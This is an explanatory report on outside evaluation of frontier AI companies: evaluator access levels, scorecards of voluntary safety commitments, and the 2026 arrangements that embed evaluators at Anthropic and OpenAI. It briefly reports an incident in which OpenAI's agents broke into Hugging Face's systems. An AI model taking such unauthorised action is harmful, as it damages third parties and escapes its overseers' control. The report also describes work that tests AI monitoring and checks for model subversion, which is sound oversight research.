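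The developer could have kept the evaluator from discovering this by withholding the unrestricted version, the reasoning traces or the extra time. The first score roughly reflected what a casual user could do on launch day, but determined users find ways round refusals, and anyone who steals a model can remove them.

Limited access can also produce false alarms. An evaluator without time to repeat a test may mistake a model's lucky success for a reliable ability. A developer confident that its model is safe therefore has its own reason to allow more time.

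#### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, to give companies and evaluators a shared way to describe what a test involved.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompting, including versions without safeguards, copies from earlier in training, and reasoning traces | Topics in or left out of the training data, the model's standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, details of safety filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
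| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also detailed methods behind internal tests, and settings for the model's tools | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Also full access to the model's internals and filters | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or cases where the release decision depends on the results |

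The authors believe that the levels match three standards in the European Union's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement.

Even at the lowest level, evaluators would get far more time than the week or so that Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluators had. However, the paper is inconsistent about AL1. It says evaluators at this level lack the time to design their own tests, but elsewhere it treats 20 business days as enough.

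AL2 is the most useful target of the three, because the authors think it is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers now. They argue that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and that existing safeguards, such as controlled interfaces and non-disclosure agreements, could probably deal with any that remain. To show that AL2 matches the current state of the art, they cite companies that had already allowed fine-tuning or shown token probabilities. Those examples come from different occasions, so they don't show that any evaluator has had every part of AL2 at once, but they do make it harder for a developer to argue that any one part is impossible.

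The levels describe only what an evaluator can examine and for how long. A developer could accurately report granting AL3 access even if it chose the evaluator itself and barred it from publishing.

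## How well have companies kept their written commitments?

The largest developers can point to public evidence that they kept about three-quarters of their 2023 promises to the White House, but the record on outside access is much weaker. Twelve companies have published the safety frameworks promised at Seoul in 2024, but those frameworks commit them to very little outside checking. Both findings come from researchers who scored companies' own documents, which can make a company look better or worse than it is.

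### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. The eight commitments were too broad to mark as kept or broken, so the researchers divided them into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a 1 if the company had published enough to show it had done what the indicator described and a 0 if they found nothing or too little.

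They counted only what the companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or about 76%, and all four authors settled the rest by discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' wording. For example, it is hard to mark a company on whether it is "protecting children" without a definition of what that involves.

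The average score was 53.3%. (Wang and colleagues give 52% in their abstract in the conference proceedings.) OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which signed about a year after most of the others, came last with 13.3%.

OpenAI's marks show how the scoring works.

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | What OpenAI missed | Average of all 16 companies |
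|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 3 of 3 | Nothing | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | Nothing | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect insider threats | 17% or 23% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 of 2 | Nothing | 34% |
| Watermarking of audio and images | 4 of 4 | Nothing | 92% |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | The model's limitations; its appropriate uses | 64% |
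| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Empowering trust and safety teams | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI | 35% |

OpenAI scored 25 out of 30 points, or 83.3%. Every indicator counts equally, so the commitment on public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as the one on outsiders' reports, which has two. If each commitment counted equally instead, OpenAI would score 85% and the average company 49%.

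The average score for weight security has two values because Wang and colleagues' text and table differ on one company. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored nothing, but the table gives it full marks. The lower average, 17%, is probably right, since the text also states that no company got full marks and that only Anthropic described an insider-threat programme. But 17% is weak evidence that companies guard their models badly, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all.

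The watermarking average, by contrast, is inflated because the authors gave full marks to companies whose models don't produce audio or images, on the grounds that they had nothing to watermark. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way.

### The marks for outside access

Eight of the 16 companies got the point for external red teaming: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. To earn it, a company had to describe an organised exercise by outside experts, and a bug bounty didn't count. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the further point for testing every kind of risk the White House had listed.

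Some of those eight points look generous. Nvidia and Stability AI got theirs for taking part in the public red-teaming event at the 2023 DEF CON convention, but the companies had promised outside testing for every major release in scope. The flagship models assessed, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5, came out in 2024, so nobody at the convention could have tested them.

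Amazon's score of 0 for external red teaming may be too harsh. The accompanying note was "No relevant evidence found", but the same table includes Amazon's report that it used external red teams, though it hadn't published the results. So there was some evidence, even if Amazon may not have described the outside team's work fully enough to earn the point.

The average score for reporting by outsiders was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero. Only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI got full marks. The average is probably too low, because the White House text let companies choose between setting up a new bounty or contest and adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty. The study scores the two options separately, so Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta, which each did one, scored 50%, although they had promised only one. If either option counts as keeping the commitment, the average rises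 to 50%.

The eight scores of zero are harder to excuse because outsiders won't submit reports for a bounty they haven't heard of, whereas a company can have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private.

A company can also score full marks while giving outside researchers little access. Anthropic's bounty for safety problems in its models was open only to people it invited. OpenAI earned a point for extending its bug bounty to "model issues", but in 2024 it still paid nothing for reports of biased or dangerous answers. The researcher with 5,000 pairs of job applications would have got little from either scheme.

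On the indicator for sharing information with governments, Wang and colleagues awarded a point for letting government testers examine models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Across this indicator, external red teaming and the two bounty indicators, the 16 companies earned 21 of 64 possible points (33%). That is well below their overall average, although the gap would narrow if either kind of bounty counted as enough.

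### What published documents can hide

Google scored 0 for sharing information with governments, although Google DeepMind had reportedly let UK AISI test a model before release. The commitment refers to "governments", so British testing ought to count. But the authors didn't accept press reports as evidence, and they evidently found nothing suitable from Google itself.

They counted only the companies' own publications so that each company would control its score and could raise it by publishing more. They acknowledge, though, that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that gave several outside teams excellent access under confidentiality agreements could have kept its promise and still scored zero.

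The method can also reward a company for a policy it doesn't apply. OpenAI got its point for external red teaming because it had launched a network of outside experts. It would have kept that point even if it had never asked the network to test another model. A scorer who reads only the announcement can't tell how many experts took part, how long they had or whether anyone acted on their findings.

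Relying on the companies' own claims of success would be worse. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models for anyone to read. Salesforce cited its bug bounty without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each commitment with the actions it took, so outsiders can at least see what to check.

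### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments on outside evaluation are too vague to score, but it is easier to check whether each signatory kept its promise to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy explaining which severe risks a company looks for in its models and what it will do when it finds them.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 companies that had published a frontier safety framework by October 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It also lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung also signed at Seoul but appear in neither list.

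The 12 companies were counted in October, eight months after the February deadline, so some may have missed it. xAI had only a draft in February and didn't finish its framework until August.

The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, marked each framework against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each criterion has a scale from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (as good as it could be), and "we may" scores lower than "we will". The median company scored 18%. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. (An earlier version of the paper gave Anthropic 35%.)

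These scores are low partly by design, since the criteria describe an ideal that no AI company has reached. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by borrowing from their competitors, though they would still have to carry out the promises they copied.

Several of the criteria deal with outside review.

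| What the framework should promise | Highest marks | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders help design or check the tests of a model's capabilities | None above 25% | 25% or less |
| Outsiders repeat those tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | 25% or less |
| Outsiders repeat the tests of safeguards | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% | 0–10% |
| Outsiders verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | OpenAI and G42, 25% each | No verification process described |
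| Outside audit | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% | Cohere 25%; Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10% each |
| No interference with outsiders' reports | None above 0% | 0% |

The marks for repeating tests matter because replication lets outsiders find out whether a company tested its model properly. Anthropic got 50% for repeated safeguard tests by committing to publish its evaluation materials. OpenAI promised to work with outside testers on its safeguards if it judged that this was necessary and that the available testing was good enough.

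The marks for audits are higher, but the audits are fairly narrow. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer would check whether Anthropic had followed its procedures but not whether they kept the risk low. OpenAI promised outside checks on its security and stress tests of its safeguards, but no audit of whether it was following the framework as a whole.

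G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, got the top mark for a firm promise of annual audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The mark may still be fair, but G42 had the advantage of advice from the people who would later score it. The researchers also suggest that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

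The zeros for non-interference are the most worrying result for evaluators. In the 12 frameworks, no company promised that outsiders could write their reports independently and without suppression. An evaluator with a finding a company dislikes therefore has no written promise to cite, though this isn't evidence that any company has suppressed a report.

### When a company rewrites its promise

Scoring a framework doesn't show whether the company follows it. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report what a model can do and how they tested it.

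The following month, xAI published the final version of its framework, with weaker promises than the draft. It dropped the February draft's specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. By then, according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its hacking ability. The draft had also committed xAI to letting external red teams test its safeguards. In the final version, xAI wrote only that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications, which does not commit it to letting them test anything.

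Google DeepMind also loosened its framework. In the second version, it said it "will" update its written case for a model's safety through red teaming and new threat analysis. In the third, published in September 2025, it said it "may" do so if monitoring after release showed a need. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who is responsible.

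A company can therefore avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. This makes compliance hard to measure over time, because a company that follows its latest framework perfectly may be doing less than it promised a year earlier. Some changes may be sensible, since early promises can turn out to be badly designed, and a company may improve its practice while simplifying its public document. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell which has happened. Anthropic did give extensive reasons when it removed its promise to pause development unilaterally in February 2026. (Its 34% is for the version before that change.)

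### How far do the scorecards agree?

Of the eight companies that appear in both studies, OpenAI and Anthropic have the two highest scores in each, and Nvidia and Cohere have the two lowest. In both studies, companies promise or disclose less about outside checking than about many other topics.

The levels are very different, however. OpenAI scored 83% in Wang and colleagues' study and 33% in Stelling and colleagues', mostly because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for meeting what they considered the minimum acceptable standard. Stelling and colleagues compared companies with an ideal that the companies had never promised to meet, so a low score in their study means a weak framework rather than a broken promise. Neither score is much use without an explanation of its scale.

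Rankings in the middle of the table also depend on which evidence the scorers consider. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's framework explains more clearly how its models might cause harm and how it will monitor them after release. AI Lab Watch, an independent scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which had a new edition in December 2025, also ranked Google DeepMind higher. Those two scorecards include other evidence, such as published safety research and model cards, so a company with a vague framework can gain marks elsewhere. The individual marks for testing and audits are more informative about outside access than the totals.

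Melissa Heikkilä reached similar conclusions in MIT Technology Review by asking the companies directly. Six of the seven original signatories answered her questions a year after the first White House commitments. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red teaming and watermarking but less evidence of progress on information sharing and reporting by outsiders. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, though the companies supplied the evidence here too.

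### Did the promises change what companies did?

None of these studies can show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because none compares companies' actions with what they would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues searched for actions from the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, so some of the actions they credited may predate the commitments. OpenAI's outside testing did, because the company used outside testers on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, four months before its commitment to the White House.

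The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that joined that September scored 44.6%. This gap is weak evidence that signing works, because both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, and two extra months can't explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House had started with most of the leading developers, which had more staff and more public attention than a typical signatory.

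The effect of the Seoul commitments is just as hard to isolate. Signing them was neither necessary nor sufficient for publishing a framework. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and six companies that signed had not published one by October 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed nor published, which might suggest that signing made some difference. Seoul may have had more influence on companies such as Naver and Nvidia, which were less prominent in the debate about AI safety, but new legal requirements in California and the European Union give even them another reason to have a framework.

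Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, describing what they did about each one and whether they changed anything as a result. Outsiders couldn't fully trust such a report, but they could check its claims against the company's earlier behaviour. The White House did not ask for one in 2023.

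## What became of the 2026 promise to embed outside evaluators?

Anthropic gave six outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own staff about a month after promising it. OpenAI made a similar promise on the same day as Anthropic, but took two months to sign agreements with four organisations, on much narrower terms. Both companies chose the evaluators, so the promises did not help independent researchers.

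### What the two chief executives promised

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps and said Anthropic would take the first, letting independent evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did. Nolan (2026) described this access as permanent.

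Amodei's promise was far more detailed than any of the White House or Seoul commitments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he named METR as an example and said the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models' alignment during training.

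Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that he liked the idea of giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and said his company would do the same. Because he was answering Amodei, most readers took him to be accepting Amodei's terms.

A few days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. OpenAI also said that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts. That requirement is hard to reconcile with employee-like access, though it sounds like ordinary good practice. An assessor with a fixed scope who notices something odd may have to stop and renegotiate before looking in another team's files, which an employee can often do without asking.

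### What evaluators had been allowed before

Embedding had some precedent. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise at Anthropic, in which a METR staff member tested the company's systems for monitoring AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Two visits to OpenAI that summer show the terms the company offered before Altman made his promise.

From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tested OpenAI's monitoring. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Someone accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the building. They found weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has since fixed.

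The publication terms were stricter than the access terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in late October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two organisations couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future.

The other visit followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood researchers investigate. The Indian Express reported that they planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three trips. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps. Because they had so much material and so little time, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. In their report, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's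 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they acknowledged that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

OpenAI redacted non-public information from that report too. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted worrying that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and said this worry had shaped their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction.

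So a company can influence a report without asking for any changes, even if the evaluator is free to publish. This doesn't mean that METR and Redwood softened their findings, and they were honest enough to mention the issue.

### The argument over who controls the report

Evaluators tried to settle the terms in advance. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

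METR also defined employee-level access that month. It said people assessing an unreleased model should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include the training code. The definition is sensible because it ties access to the evaluator's work. An evaluator studying deception needs whatever the company's own deception researchers use, but not unrelated company data.

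Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the ideas under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible.

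Both companies disputed parts of this account. In Reuters' paraphrase, Anthropic said that seeking significant control "did not accurately characterize all" of its discussions, so it may have sought such control in some. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. A company can still control much of a report without approving all of it. Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, which might cover nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company.

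The evidence about the talks comes mostly from unnamed people, some of whom may have wanted to pressure the companies. If so, it may have worked, since Reuters published its article in the same week that Anthropic announced its terms.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Its staff could share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

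The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material, and the models' architecture (how the company has built them). The first two are easy to defend, since an evaluator could learn most of what matters about a model's safety without them. Withholding the architecture could matter more, because a model's design may affect how well anyone can monitor its reasoning. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers, but it says it generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* also reports that the six evaluators may not share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

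METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This is a big improvement on the summer's terms at OpenAI, under which the researchers couldn't independently disclose redactions.

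On paper, Anthropic delivered most of what Amodei had promised. The six got the equipment, the internal access and the freedom to publish. The gap is in details of the architecture, and it is modest if the company shares them when they matter.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in comments collected by Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, and expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up. Krell hadn't seen the team at work, but the Hugging Face investigators' reliance on AI agents suggests that he has a point. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive, and hoped the arrangement would become standard.

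#### Who pays METR?

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. In August, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, so it doesn't need a developer's fee to survive.

Companies do give METR free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer could disrupt METR's other work by withdrawing this access, without reducing its funding. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's funding protects it from the most direct pressure, but its admission about the Hugging Face report shows that it still faces subtler pressure.

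### The lower tiers, and Accenture

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access, with similar rights to publish.

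SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the bottom tier. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, the one on chemical and biological weapons. The biology tester from the earlier example might find a job there, but he couldn't publish a damning review if Anthropic objected. SecureBio lacks the freedom from editorial control that Amodei had said evaluators should have.

Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Anthropic's explanation is partly reasonable, because an inexperienced evaluator can misread a result. But Anthropic could address that by commenting on a draft, so it doesn't need the power to stop publication.

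Anthropic's choice of evaluator raises a separate problem, a possible conflict of interest. In September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty would evaluate and adversarially test models and check whether they behave as intended. Accenture makes money by advising other companies on technology. If it helps clients adopt Claude, or hopes to, it could lose business by publishing a report that discourages them.

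Anthropic has set four conditions for outside evaluators: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It says independent evaluators should have no stake in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet this condition if its business with Anthropic is small and Faculty's evaluators are properly separated from its sales staff, but an outsider would need to see the commercial relationship to judge. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". The details of Faculty's access and reporting were still undecided in October.

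The experts Reuters consulted had a broader worry, which applies to METR and SecureBio as well: the companies choose their own reviewers.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which would all work more closely with its internal systems than most of its earlier testers had.

OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, said the outside evaluators would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, and checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). OpenAI linked the programme to its promises under the White House Accord. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length in thezvi, noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's September pledge.

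Each organisation has its own task and its own terms.

Apollo Research has the most detailed agreement. A team of six will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, which the agreement calls subversion. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. It will publish one report on the training claim and another on the other three.

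The first claim is close to the question the deception researcher in the earlier example wanted to answer. Apollo will get much of what he needed, including training data, checkpoints, records of changes to training, and conversations with researchers who can explain them. No outside academic has been offered similar access under this programme.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, and alarms raised by OpenAI's monitors. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

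Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then have access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

**Goodfire** will study the models' internals during training, which could be the deepest technical access of the four. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like" contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is decent evidence of independence, but a company that a developer recently tried to buy is still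 an unusual choice of assessor.

#### What happens when an employee tells Apollo something

Much of the criticism stems from the rules on talking to staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

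Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that her team dropped a test after a model failed it. Apollo can't publish this on her word alone, but it can if it finds independent evidence, such as the deleted test or a record of the decision. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for a formal attestation confirming what she said. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would learn that something was missing but not what it was.

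There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, since engineers misremember things and repeat office gossip, and a careful evaluator would want a second source anyway. But the confirming evidence might be in a conversation on Slack, the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use, and none of the four assessors has access to it, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. The assessors would then have to rely on OpenAI to confirm an engineer's claim about the company.

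The redaction rules are closer to Anthropic's. OpenAI can't demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. However, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that a conclusion depends on. It can also withhold information from the team because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic and SecureBio | OpenAI and its four assessors |
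|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in? | Six METR employees | SecureBio's reviewers | Apollo (a team of six), METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| To what? | Internal systems and staff, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams have them. Excludes customer data, privileged legal material and, normally, architecture | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Selected models, data and records, different for each assessor. No Slack |
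| When, and for how long? | Announced in October 2026; Amodei had promised permanent access | One review at a time so far | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more planned |
| On what terms of publication? | No veto; redactions in narrow categories set beforehand | Needs Anthropic's approval | Apollo: redactions of confidential information, and limits on using what staff say. Transluce: nothing on internal-only models |
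| What follows a refusal? | METR can criticise a redaction publicly | Without approval, SecureBio can't publish | Apollo can report a declined attestation and explain its effect |

METR takes part in both companies' programmes. Its team can investigate a question across most of Anthropic's safety work, but at OpenAI it can study only one training run.

### Is this employee-level access?

Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's descriptions, in which Apollo and Transluce can talk to researchers but METR's listed resources don't include staff. She asked people to imagine being an employee who could discuss the company only with approved colleagues. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI in many cases approves individual members of the assessors' teams, and that the company set different terms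 for each organisation.

Mowshowitz made what may be the most important criticism, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first job on Amodei's list. Finding that a model behaves well doesn't show whether the company would have followed its rules if the model had behaved badly. The agreements do cover another of Amodei's jobs, examining alignment during training, and Apollo's work on internal use covers part of a third, reporting incidents.

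OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to "deepen these relationships over time" and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors would have "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

Standards are lacking, but that doesn't explain the narrow terms, because Anthropic had none to follow either when it gave METR much broader access a month earlier. The promise to deepen access is more persuasive in Transluce's case, because the company has described a second, wider assessment. For METR, the promise so far amounts to a second project with no agreed scope.

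The critics see some value in the programme. Nathan Calvin, who called METR's part extremely narrow, also thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. OpenAI has brought in four organisations with different skills and listed source code among the resources it may share, whereas Anthropic normally withholds its architecture. Apollo may well learn things about training that no outsider has learned. But Altman promised something like an employee's access, and the programme falls short of that because its access lasts a few months, covers one agreed subject and excludes the company's internal conversations.

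### The three dismissals

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He treated this as the ostensible reason and left open whether the dismissals were justified.

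The three former employees have focused on the access itself. All three see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised the access, and that nobody had a good answer.

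These accounts don't contradict each other. Balesni complains about how OpenAI treated auditors, but his complaint doesn't establish why he lost his job. OpenAI may have enforced a confidentiality rule that any company would enforce, or it may have punished people for being too helpful to outsiders. Determining which would require knowing what the former employees shared, with whom, and what their managers had authorised. Having just lost their jobs, they have a reason to think badly of OpenAI, but they are also among the few critics who have seen the negotiations from inside.

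Whichever account is right, an engineer on Apollo's approved list now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over information shared in a safety collaboration, and she may decide to answer only the questions she is asked. Evaluators value these conversations because staff mention things nobody thought to ask about, so even a justified dismissal could make the assessments less informative unless OpenAI spells out what employees may say.

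### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large developers said less. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI both expressed support for Amodei's essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That support did not commit either company to embedding outside evaluators. Musk's full endorsement was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he outlined no specific policy.

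Google and Meta had already taken part in a METR pilot in early 2026. Each participant gave METR its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

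The pilot assessed companies, not individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals that don't depend on product launches. Both features would suit an embedded evaluator, but the companies had more control over disclosure than Anthropic now has over METR's reports. xAI has given METR access and free use of its models for evaluations. All three companies also signed the White House Accord, which calls for an outside auditor but doesn't require the auditor to work inside the company or have an employee's access.

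### The first reports

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report soon after the new arrangement began. The first, published on 20 October, covered misalignment in high-stakes settings. The second, published on 5 November, covered the risks of using AI to automate AI research. NPR was probably referring to the second review when it reported that an outside evaluation of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own work had caused concern in the field.

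Embedding does not explain these reviews. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, well before its staff were embedded there, and the first of the new reviews came out five days after the announcement. A better test of embedding will be whether the six publish something that an outside reviewer couldn't have written, such as an account of an incident Anthropic hadn't disclosed or a safety rule it hadn't followed.

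OpenAI's assessors will take longer. If both had started on the day of the announcement, Transluce's six weeks would have ended on 28 December and Apollo's four months would end in mid-March 2027. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reported in November that the project had no known start date.

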